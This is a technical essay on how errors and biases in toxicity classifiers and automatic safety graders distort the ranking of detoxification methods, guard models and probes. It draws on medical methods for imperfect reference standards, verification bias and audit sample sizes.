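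Other evidence for dialect bias comes from text that people wrote. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, scored 10,000 tweets in each of two dialects with toxic-bert, a classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. The average score was 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for Standard American English. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, and Ghimire assumed that all of them were harmless, so part of the gap could reflect real differences in content. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 general language models also rated speakers of African American Vernacular English as more toxic.

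Human labels may not expose this bias, because annotators can share it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a 2019 experiment in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if the researchers told them its likely dialect. A classifier trained on labels from annotators who weren't told the dialect would agree with those labels and still misjudge tweets in that dialect.

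Classifiers also miss some kinds of abuse against the groups whose names they tend to flag. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to detect hate speech. They flagged too many replies arguing against hate and too many reclaimed slurs, but missed hate in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. A detoxification method that replaced open insults with coded ones would therefore appear more effective than it was.

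Language can affect scores even more than dialect. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. With errors that large, comparing the scores of a model that answers in Hindi with those of one that answers in English would reveal very little.

### When the classifier changes

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it. Scores published in different years could therefore come from different versions of the classifier, even though the papers all named Perspective. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts.

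The researchers first rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 in the scores published in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023. Only 232 prompts had moved from non-toxic to toxic, so the newer version of the classifier was far more likely to rate a text non-toxic.

A change like this can alter a ranking only if different models' outputs are scored by different versions of the classifier. This happened in HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models, because HELM scored each model's outputs when it added the model and kept the result. In April 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs at once. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved most, from 35th to 23rd place (first is least toxic), although its toxic fraction fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

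Small changes could have such large effects because many models had nearly the same score. After rescoring, the models in 17th and 34th place were less than two percentage points apart. No other model rose or fell by more than five places, and the least toxic models hardly moved.

Rescoring also changed the comparison between detoxification methods. The paper introducing a new method, UDDIA, had come out only a few months earlier and took older methods' scores from a 2021 paper. Rescoring cut UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%, but UDDIA became more toxic relative to the other methods because their scores had fallen too. DAPT, which continues a model's training on non-toxic text, became relatively less toxic. The other methods kept roughly the same relative positions. Pozzobon and colleagues warn that such shifts can change the order of methods, but the shifts they describe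 are in the relative distances between methods.

A new method has an unfair advantage if its developers score it with a more permissive version of the classifier than the one used for the older results. It can also gain one if they score the new outputs but keep old scores for the openings. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic openings, and the toxic group based on the 2020 scores included thousands of openings that the 2023 version scored as non-toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the openings as well as the outputs, the models looked more toxic, especially on toxic openings.

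The study did not compare either version with human labels, so it does not show which was more accurate. The new HELM ranking is more consistent than the old one, but it could still be wrong.

### Rewrites, negation and the word "you"

Some detoxification methods rewrite toxic sentences instead of changing the model that produced them. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, compared guided rewrites, in which a language model received a list of the harmful words and had to change only those, with unguided rewrites, in which it could change the whole sentence. Thirty-one people compared the results for 60 sentences. They preferred the unguided rewrite for 39 and the guided one for 15, and had no clear preference for the other six.

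Either method could win on automatic scores. Park combined the drop in Perspective's toxicity score with a measure of how closely the rewrite resembled the original, and varied the weight on each. On 30 of the sentences, guided rewriting won 87% of comparisons when only similarity counted and 23% when only toxicity counted. The winner changed when toxicity's weight rose from 0.2 to 0.4. So the method people preferred overall also won on Perspective's scores alone, and the result reversed because of the weight given to similarity.

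The automatic measures missed a pattern in the human preferences. For the 30 sentences that Park had classed as strongly harmful, people were almost evenly divided, with 14 preferences for guided rewriting and 13 for unguided. For the 30 milder sentences, there was 1 preference for guided rewriting and 26 for unguided. Neither Perspective-based scores on a separate set of 300 sentences nor two language-model graders on the original 60 showed as large a difference. GPT-4o, one of these graders, favoured unguided rewriting overall, as people did, but agreed with them on individual sentences barely more often than chance. The study was small and covered only one model's rewrites. People were judging meaning as well as toxicity, so their preferences don't measure Perspective's error rate.

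Words like "not" are another source of false positives. Perspective scored a comment 0.8 when it ended by telling readers they were "not an idiot", compared with 0.95 for the original insult. Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, inserted "not" before the offensive words in about 800 toxic comments, and Perspective rated only 0.3% of the results as non-toxic. The other 99.7% were not necessarily all errors, because the researchers assumed that every altered comment was harmless, but some still contained other insults. They also chose which words to negate partly by Perspective's own scores, and their references suggest that they did much of the work in 2022. Perspective does mistake negated insults for toxic comments, but how often it does so in ordinary text is unknown.

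General language models are likely to take over much of Perspective's work, and they have their own biases. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested seven of these models on news comments that crowd workers had labelled. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that did not contain "you" or a related word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Replacing "you" with "they" removed many of the false alarms, which shows the word itself caused them.

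This bias reversed a finding. By the crowd's labels, comments became slightly less toxic further down a chain of replies, by 0.12 percentage points per level. By Haiku's labels, they became more toxic, by 0.93 points per level, because deeper replies more often address someone directly. False alarms from Detoxify, the older open classifier, barely rose with depth. In a smaller sample where the models flagged equal numbers of comments, Haiku agreed with the crowd more overall than the open model Gemma did, but it still got the direction of the trend wrong, while Gemma got it right.

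However, people wrote the comments, and Yue and Vance did not find the same over-flagging when they tested Haiku on conversations with chatbots. The over-flagging may therefore not affect comparisons of safety methods, but a researcher could check by comparing false positive rates on outputs with and without the word "you".

### After Perspective closes

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February. Pozzobon and colleagues had advised researchers to rescore old outputs whenever they compared a new method with published results, but nobody will be able to do this with Perspective from January 2027.

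Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but the archive can't be used to score a new model's outputs. To compare a new method with an old one, researchers will have to grade both sets of outputs with another classifier. They can do this only if the earlier team published its outputs or someone can generate them again.

The replacement may also repeat Perspective's errors. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its developers warn that it tends to treat swearing as toxic regardless of tone and may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Researchers can keep using the same copy of Detoxify, but OpenAI's moderation service keeps the same name for its latest model when the model changes, so a comparison that relies on it could go out of date as HELM's did.

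## What if the methods being ranked are themselves detectors?

Some safety methods are detectors. Guard models screen requests or responses, monitors check what a model does as it works, and probes look for signs of harm in a model's internal activity. Researchers rank detectors by comparing their verdicts with reference labels, which often come from an automatic grader instead of people. When the grader mislabels a case, a detector that labels it correctly is marked wrong.

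### A perfect detector with 35% recall

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and the grader used to produce the answer key has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a false positive rate of 0.20. It labels 277 outputs as harmful, of which 97 are harmful and 180 are harmless. A perfect detector flags exactly the 100 harmful outputs. Only 97 of those are among the 277, so its recall against the key is 35%, while a detector that reproduces the grader's labels, including its mistakes, has a recall of 100%.

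When the grader under-flags, the perfect detector mainly loses precision. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a false positive rate of 0.01 labels 40 harmful and 9 harmless outputs as harmful. The perfect detector flags 40 of those 49, a recall of 82%, but only 40 of its 100 flags count as correct, a precision of 40%.

The table adds an ordinary detector that catches 80% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, with errors unrelated to the grader's:

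| Detector | True recall and precision | Against the over-flagging key | Against the under-flagging key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 100% | 35%, 97% | 82%, 40% |
| Ordinary | 80%, 64% | 31%, 69% | 66%, 26% |
| Copy of the over-flagging grader | 97%, 35% | 100%, 100% | |
| Copy of the under-flagging grader | 40%, 82% | | 100%, 100% |

A perfect detector's recall against a grader's key equals the grader's precision, and its precision equals the grader's recall. Because the grader's precision depends on how common harm is, the detector's measured recall does too. If only 1% of outputs were harmful, its recall against the over-flagging key would be below 5%.

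Low scores don't necessarily mean a wrong ranking. Suppose the detectors' errors are independent of the key's: among harmful outputs, and separately among harmless ones, a detector is no more likely to err where the grader erred. Then, on average,

**measured J = true J × (P + N − 1)**

where P is the grader's precision and N is the share of outputs it leaves unflagged that are truly harmless. The bracket is the same for every detector tested on those outputs, so as long as it is positive, ranking by J gives the right order. The same holds for AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive output above a random negative one. Its distance from 0.5, the value for guessing, shrinks by the same factor. With the over-flagging key the factor is about 0.35, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 0.67.

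F1 scores can rank detectors in the wrong order even when errors are independent. A detector that catches 60% of the harm and never raises a false alarm has an F1 of 35% against the over-flagging key, while one that flags every output has 43%. Their scores against the truth would be 75% and 18%.

### Imperfect reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a new diagnostic method against an older, fallible one, which they call an imperfect reference standard. Valenstein (1990), in *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards*, warned that even a highly accurate standard can considerably distort a new test's measured performance. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite one of Valenstein's hypothetical examples, in which a test with a true sensitivity of 98% appears to have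 a sensitivity of 67.1%. A drop of that size would occur if about a third of the people the standard classified as ill were healthy and nearly all of them were correctly negative on the new test.

Independent errors usually make a new test look worse, because whenever the standard is wrong and the new test is right, the new test is counted as wrong. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, a study of 623 patient samples, found this with tests for the gut bacterium campylobacter. The usual standard, bacterial culture, misses some infections. Treating it as the truth understated both the sensitivity and the specificity of every new test.

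Shared errors have the opposite effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* constructs an example in which the standard misses half of all infections but never raises a false alarm. The new test's true sensitivity is 80%, and researchers also measure 80% if its errors are independent of the standard's. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients (a correlation of 0.4 among the ill), the measured sensitivity is 96%, because the standard also misses most of the infections that the new test misses, and those don't count against the new test.

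Hawkins and colleagues caution that the bias can go in either direction, depending on which cases the standard gets wrong. For this reason, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* prefers the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" to sensitivity and specificity when the standard is imperfect.

Safety papers would be clearer if they used the same terms. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) graded 400 responses with both Llama Guard and a judge based on a DeepSeek model. Llama Guard called 62 unsafe, the DeepSeek judge called 49 unsafe, and 36 were on both lists. The paper uses Llama Guard as the reference and reports a false negative rate of 41.9% for the DeepSeek judge. If the DeepSeek judge were the reference, Llama Guard would have a false negative rate of 27%.

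### Do detectors gain from sharing a family with the grader?

The clearest evidence that a detector and a grader could make the same mistakes comes from multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. Agreement on errors was somewhat higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

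Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for scoring the others. The key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that wrote it, especially models from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a right answer gets no credit where the key is wrong. A guard model better than the grader could lose marks in the same way.

Safety benchmarks rarely allow such a direct test. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) ranked probes and language-model monitors by how well they recognised conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the labels, and the researchers dropped cases that it rated as ambiguous or was unsure about. As a check, the researchers labelled 20 samples from each of six datasets themselves, with two people reading each sample. They agreed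 with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time. On a dataset of requests written to elicit harmful behaviour, those figures fell to 75% and 58%.

The check suggests that GPT-4o's labels were reasonable for fairly clear cases, but about 120 samples are too few to show much about which mistakes GPT-4o makes. The results also cannot show whether a GPT model would have gained, because the main comparison used only Llama and Gemma models.

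GPT-4o also labelled the probes' training data, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have learned GPT-4o's particular interpretation of "high-stakes". When trained only on synthetic examples, the probes did worse than a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. They overtook it after further training on GPT-4o-labelled examples from the test datasets. Some of that gain is probably real adaptation to new kinds of text, but some could come from learning GPT-4o's labelling patterns, and we can't tell the two apart using these labels.

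*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hints that a detector scores better when it is graded against its own labels. The paper scored five guard models on recognising harmful requests, using labels from their source datasets, and on recognising harmful responses, using labels from automatic judges. Llama Guard, which the paper names as the source of the response labels, came first on responses, with an AUROC of 0.853, and third on requests.

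I wouldn't read much into this. Llama Guard led on responses by only 0.011, and a guard can be better at one task than the other. A grader scored only against its own verdicts should also get close to 1, so the labels were probably not just Llama Guard's verdicts on the same text. Li and colleagues still left Llama Guard out of their comparison of probes and guards on responses.

Where a judge had helped write a key, they also used leave-one-out labels, scoring the judge against the other judges' verdicts. This keeps a judge's own verdicts from raising its score but, as they note, doesn't remove errors that the judges share. They had no usable human check because they could not recover the human labels behind the agreement figures in an earlier draft, which they withdrew. In a later experiment, a probe trained on judge-derived labels reached an AUROC of 0.983 on new requests to a Llama model.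 The probe predicts the judges' verdicts well, but how well it predicts harm depends on how often those verdicts are correct.

### Why rechecking only the disagreements is biased

Having someone recheck only the cases where a new detector and the key disagree can raise the detector's score but never lower it. Medical researchers call this remedy discrepant analysis. If the recheck shows that the detector was right, an apparent error becomes a correct answer; otherwise the score stays the same. Nobody rechecks the cases where the detector and the key made the same mistake, so those mistakes still count as correct answers.

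*Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) gives a real example with 324 patients. A new test for chlamydia detected 20 of the 23 infections found by culture, a sensitivity of 87.0%. The two tests disagreed on ten patients, and a third test, PCR, settled those cases. This raised the new test's sensitivity to 92.3%, or 24 of 26.

However, the original researchers had also run PCR on the 294 patients who had tested negative on both tests, and it found two more infections. If everyone positive on culture or PCR counts as infected, the new test detected 24 of 29 infections, or 82.8%. So the partial recheck raised the original estimate, but the fuller one lowered it. The estimate depends heavily on the cases that discrepant analysis ignores. If PCR had found nine infections among those 294 patients instead of two, the sensitivity would have been 67%.

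In the worked example with 1,000 outputs, a detector that copies the grader has no disagreements with it to recheck, so it keeps its perfect score. A detector that is always right disagrees with the grader on 183 outputs, and if an infallible reader rechecks them all, its score also becomes perfect. Rechecking each detector's disagreements separately would therefore leave the two tied.

If the key is corrected where one detector disagrees with it, scoring every detector against the new key favours that detector. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit of benchmark labels by the developers of a guard system. The audit included cases that their system had flagged but that were labelled safe in the key, and the system's lead over other guards grew afterwards. The corrections may all be right, but a fair comparison would also have required auditing the cases where rival guards disagreed with the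 key.

The method used to settle disagreements also matters. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* reviewed studies that used other PCR tests to recheck the results of a new PCR-based test. When the new test had found an infection that standard methods had not, the recheck generally supported the new test, as the reviewers expected. A language model used to settle disputes between a key and a guard built on a similar model could likewise favor the guard.

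Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that discrepant analysis usually biases estimates upward. But Hawkins and colleagues point out that the uncorrected figure, which is usually too low, may be even further from the truth. They propose rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well, and weighting the results by how common each kind of case is.

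### Composite references and latent class models

Alonzo and Pepe recommend a composite reference standard, a fixed rule that combines several tests, such as "infected if either culture or PCR is positive". The rule must leave out the test under evaluation, so that the test can't influence the standard it is judged against.

Researchers who use a composite treat its verdicts as the truth, which is reasonable only if the rule suits the errors of its components. An "either" rule works when each component misses cases but rarely raises false alarms, as with culture and PCR. If the components were over-flagging graders, the composite would include every grader's false alarms. False alarms distort the result in the typhoid example, where one component of the composite has a specificity of only about 85%, by my calculation from the reported figures, and the new test's sensitivity against the composite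 is 52.5% instead of the true 80%.

Latent class models estimate how accurate each test is without treating any test as the truth. They assume that each case belongs to one of two hidden classes, such as harmful and harmless, and that each test has its own sensitivity and specificity. The researcher then looks for the harm rate and error rates that best explain how often each combination of verdicts occurs.

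Estimating the harm rate and each test's accuracy from the data alone requires at least three tests. Three tests can produce eight combinations of verdicts, whose frequencies must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the harm rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. With two tests, there are only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

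This count assumes that the tests' errors are independent within each class. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* explains that researchers can model dependence instead, but they must still assume that all the tests measure the same condition. In the campylobacter study, the best model allowed dependence among three tests that used the same technique. Modeling each dependence adds unknowns, which require more tests or outside information.

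If the model doesn't account for shared errors, it can treat one as the truth. Suppose three graders all flag harmless answers that mention weapons, and a better detector does not. Because the three graders agree, the model will tend to classify those answers as harmful and count them as misses by the better detector.

The graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* shared many mistakes, and so do language-model judges in tests outside safety. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors had been independent. The panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found weaker but still substantial dependence, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Mixing different kinds of grader may not solve this, since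 *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors with another type of automatic judge. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

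## How can a grader's error rates be measured?

Researchers measure a grader's error rates with a calibration set, which is a set of outputs labelled by both people and the grader. The calculation is simple, but the results can be badly wrong if people label an unsuitable selection of outputs or have already seen the grader's labels. Medical researchers have studied these problems for decades because they also arise when checking a cheap diagnostic test against an expensive one.

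### Clear cases and doubtful ones

In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why many medical tests had proved worthless after promising early results. One problem they identified was that studies could include too narrow a range of patients. If all the ill people are seriously ill and all the healthy ones are plainly healthy, a test can separate the two groups and still fail on the doubtful cases that doctors need it for.

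Epidemiologists call this variation in accuracy the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases are matters of degree, and that an imperfect test mostly misclassifies people close to the dividing line. Their hypothetical test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a study comparing infected hospital patients with orthopaedic clinic patients, but 72% and 92% in the general population. If 10% of the people tested are infected, someone who tests positive has a 50% chance of being infected, compared with 78% if the first study's figures applied.

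In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) produced the effect on purpose. They compared several covid antibody tests with a laboratory measure of how well each of 856 blood samples neutralised the virus. Leaving out the 241 borderline samples raised one test's sensitivity by nearly 10 percentage points from 85.3%, and another's by about 7 points to 100%. These inflated figures were close to those the manufacturers reported.

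For a safety grader, the clearest harmless outputs are plain refusals. Bin Safi's counts show how much they can raise a grader's specificity, if we treat the labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash as the truth for the sake of the arithmetic. Gemini labelled 772 of the Gemma-3-12B answers something other than "comply". Another grader, gpt-oss-120b, labelled 40 of those "comply", so its specificity was 94.8%. But 35 of the 40 were among the 121 answers that Gemini had labelled "evasive". On the evasive answers alone, specificity was only 71%, and on the rest, nearly all of them refusals, it was 99%. (Gemini probably undercounts compliance, so some of these false alarms may be real harm.)

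The specificity of this grader would therefore depend on how often a method makes the model refuse. If 90% of one defence's harmless outputs are refusals and 10% are evasive, the error rates above give a false positive rate of 3.6%. If another defence's harmless outputs are 40% refusals and 60% evasive, the rate is 17.7%. The grader's error rate for each kind of answer is the same under both defences, but the second defence looks much worse than it should because more of its harmless outputs are evasive.

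Researchers can guard against this by sampling outputs from every method they compare and reporting specificity separately for refusals and other harmless outputs. Comparing existing test sets is a poor substitute. Only one of Mu's two sets excludes refusals, but the sets also differ in their attacks and target models. The best grader had a lower false positive rate on the set without refusals.

Sensitivity can vary in a similar way. When Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a healthier population, fewer people were ill, and a larger share of the ill had mild cases close to the dividing line. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose. A defence that makes every answer somewhat less harmful might likewise leave mostly borderline harm, which a grader is more likely to miss. Such shifts don't always happen in practice. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, and accuracy varied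 significantly with the prevalence of disease in about a third of them.

### Checking mostly what the grader flagged

When harm is rare, a random sample of outputs is mostly harmless, so researchers often read everything the grader flagged and only a few of the other outputs. This saves work, but it introduces verification bias into error rates calculated directly from the labels.

Suppose a grader flags 200 of 1,000 outputs. People check all 200 and find that 160 are harmful. They also check 40 of the 800 unflagged outputs, chosen at random, and find that 4 are harmful.

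| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (all 200 checked) | 160 | 40 |
| Unflagged (40 checked) | 4 | 36 |
| Unflagged, scaled up to 800 | 80 | 720 |

The raw counts give a sensitivity of 160 ÷ 164, or 97.6%, and a specificity of 36 ÷ 76, or 47.4%. Both are wrong because people checked every flagged output but only one in 20 unflagged outputs. Counting each checked unflagged output 20 times gives a sensitivity of 160 ÷ 240, or 66.7%, and a specificity of 720 ÷ 760, or 94.7%.

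The grader flags 200 outputs when about 240 are harmful, so it understates harm by 17%. The raw figures also give the wrong direction for this error. They show the same precision, 80%, but a recall of 97.6%, which would mean that the grader overstates harm by 22%.

Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. Write F and U for the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, p for the share of checked flagged outputs that are harmful, and m for the share of checked unflagged outputs that are harmful. Then

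**sensitivity = F × p ÷ (F × p + U × m)**

**specificity = U × (1 − m) ÷ [U × (1 − m) + F × (1 − p)]**

Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, describe another version, which weights each checked case by one divided by its chance of selection. In the example, the weights are 1 for flagged outputs and 20 for unflagged ones. Weighting also works for more complicated samples, such as one that includes extra outputs from a particular attack, as long as every output had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

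The correction assumes that people checked a random sample of the outputs within each group, as de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. If someone had picked the 40 unflagged outputs because they looked suspicious, counting each one 20 times would overstate the number of misses. Researchers who don't sample at random need to record how they chose the outputs so that they can adjust for it.

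If people check only flagged outputs, they can estimate precision, but not sensitivity or specificity. In the example, precision would still be 80%, but sensitivity could be anywhere from 17%, if all 800 unflagged outputs were harmful, to 100%, if none were. Specificity could range from 0% to 95%. Outside information narrows the range for specificity more than for sensitivity. If we knew that at most a fifth of the unflagged outputs were harmful, specificity would have to be at least 94%, but sensitivity could still be as low as 50%. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* have this limitation because people read only flagged responses.

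Checking the two groups by different methods creates another bias. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a physical test for elbow fractures. Patients who tested positive were due to have an X-ray, while most of those who tested negative got only a follow-up phone call. After the test's accuracy was corrected to the X-ray standard, it no longer met the usual criterion for ruling out fractures. An audit would have the same flaw if experts read the flagged outputs and a language model checked the rest.

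Even a correctly calculated estimate can be very imprecise. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, use an example much like the one above, in which 5 misses among 40 checked negatives give a corrected sensitivity of 57%. With 2 misses it would be 77%, and with none, 100%. They also cite a real study of a cervical cancer test in which the researchers found no misses and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single miss would have lowered that figure to 70%.

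In the example with 1,000 outputs, finding 4 harmful outputs among 40 unflagged ones gives a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 24% for the true harmful share. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 46% to 88%, while specificity would stay between 94% and 95%. Checking 200 unflagged outputs and finding 20 harmful would narrow the range for sensitivity to about 57% to 76%. After the first batch of flagged outputs, it is often more useful to check unflagged outputs than more flagged ones.

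### How people should label the outputs

Human labels are also an imperfect reference standard, and partial compliance is a common source of disagreement. For example, two careful readers using the five-point scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could disagree about whether the same partial answer is harmful. Level 2, which counts as harmless, includes answers that redirect the user or give incomplete information. Level 3, which counts as harmful, includes answers with some relevant information but heavy caveats or incomplete instructions.

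Outside labellers had to pass a ten-example quiz before they started. The researchers later reviewed 90 assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels on whether a response was harmful. This suggests that the labellers applied the scale as intended, but not that its dividing line between harmful and harmless responses suits every purpose.

Measures of agreement can hide disagreement about this line. One of Mu's two sets has three labels: failed, partially successful and successful. Its three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. This version of alpha treats a disagreement between neighbouring labels as less serious than one between "failed" and "successful". But Mu counted partial success as success, so a disagreement between "failed" and "partially successful" changes the reference label just as much. Researchers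 should also report how often annotators agreed on whether a response was harmful or harmless.

In Bin Safi's study, pairs of volunteers sorted answers into six categories and agreed with each other on 85% of 40 Qwen2.5-7B answers and 79% of 38 Gemma-3-12B answers. They agreed with the grader, Gemini, much less often on answers it had labelled "evasive" than on other answers, matching that label on fewer than half. An audit that reported only overall agreement would not show this difference.

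Researchers should decide in writing how to label difficult cases before anyone labels the outputs. Bin Safi found that some answers to harmful requests covered the opposite subject, such as how to protect card data instead of how to steal it, and decided after labelling to count these as evasive, not as refusals. In the labels from Claude Opus 5, this decision and two other adjustments raised the share of non-refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%. The share labelled "comply" hardly changed, so the effect on a harm rate was small, but the effect on a refusal rate would have been large.

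Readers who label outputs to check the grader should not know its verdict. The second problem Ransohoff and Feinstein described was that doctors who know a test result may let it influence the diagnosis, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. Similarly, a reader who knows that the grader flagged a borderline output may be more willing to call it harmful.

For a ranking, it is just as important that readers don't know which method produced each output. If they expect a new defence to work, they may judge its borderline outputs leniently. The reference labels would then favour the new defence, and comparing the grader with those labels would not reveal this bias.

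Researchers can blind human readers by removing the names of methods and mixing flagged and unflagged outputs in random order. They can also show the original request instead of the attack's disguised version, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did. Blinding will sometimes fail, because a response written as a story can reveal which attack produced it. Bin Safi, whose volunteers did not know the study's hypotheses, recommends that every jailbreak paper state whether its human readers were blinded.

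A second reader is especially useful for unflagged outputs, where each label strongly affects the estimate. In the worked example, if one of the four harmful labels were a mistake, the corrected sensitivity would rise from 66.7% to 72.7%. The second reader should also see a random sample of outputs that the first reader called harmless, because rechecking only the apparent misses can remove misses but never add any. Discrepant analysis has a similar problem.

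### How much a small audit can rule out

Suppose people find 30 harmful outputs and the grader flagged all 30. If its true miss rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance would be 21%. The audit therefore rules out miss rates above about 10% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 5% remains plausible. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of harmful outputs checked.

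The table shows what audits of different sizes can establish. The last column uses Wilson's method, as Einhauser and colleagues did. The simplest textbook formula is unsuitable for small audits because it gives a zero-width interval when there are no misses.

| Harmful outputs checked | Highest plausible miss rate if there are no misses | 95% interval if 10% are missed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3% to 26% |
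| 100 | 3% | 6% to 17% |
| 300 | 1% | 7% to 14% |

Only harmful outputs count towards these totals. At a harm rate of 5%, people would have to read about 600 randomly chosen outputs to find 30 harmful ones, and about 6,000 to find 300.

The same limits apply to false positive rates, with harmless outputs in place of harmful ones. Finding no false positives among 300 harmless outputs rules out only rates above 1%. If two defences have true harm rates of 0.6% and 0.2%, a 0.4-point difference in false positive rates can reverse their order, so even an audit of this size is too small to rule out a reversal.

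Comparing a grader's errors on two methods takes still more labels. If its sensitivity were 90% on one method and 70% on the other, an audit with 30 harmful outputs from each would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. A non-significant result from an audit of this size is therefore weak evidence that the errors are equal. All these calculations assume that outputs are independent. Responses to the same request often share difficulties, so ten responses to each of 30 requests usually provide less information than 300 responses to different requests.

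### What weak designs do to accuracy figures

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, measured how much weak designs inflate results. They analysed 184 studies of 218 tests, comparing studies that had a given weakness with studies of the same test that did not. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among the ill divided by the odds among the healthy.

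| Weakness | Factor by which the odds ratio was higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people and healthy people from separate groups | 3.0 | 2.0 to 4.5 |
| Different reference tests for positive and negative results | 2.2 | 1.5 to 3.3 |
| No criteria given for the test | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| No description of the people studied | 1.4 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Reference test read with knowledge of the result | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.9 |

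A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has an odds ratio of 16. Tripling the odds ratio would make the test look as if its sensitivity and specificity were each about 87%. The effect of unblinded reading was smaller and less certain. *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2004) also reported only limited evidence about this effect.

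Later work supports the general finding but not a fixed set of correction factors. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) found that design flaws can affect measured accuracy by different amounts in different situations. Nobody seems to have done a comparable analysis of safety graders, so we should not divide a grader's odds ratio by three because its test set mixed harmful answers from one source with refusals from another.

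A calibration set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs can still give good estimates of a grader's error rates if researchers draw it from their own experiment and account for the sampling. In *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008) similarly drew samples with chosen proportions of ill and healthy people from 1,295 patients whom doctors suspected of having a blood clot. The estimates closely matched those from the full group because all the patients came from the population that needed the test.

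Medical researchers use the QUADAS-2 tool to judge the risk of bias in studies of diagnostic tests. It covers how researchers selected patients, how they ran the test, how they established the correct diagnosis (the reference standard), and whether they checked everyone in the same way and at a suitable time. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe*, a review that used QUADAS-2, found no study with a low risk of bias in all four areas. Some studies left out patients who were difficult to diagnose. In many, researchers chose the test's cut-off after seeing the results. The most common problem with the reference standard was that it included the result of the test being evaluated.

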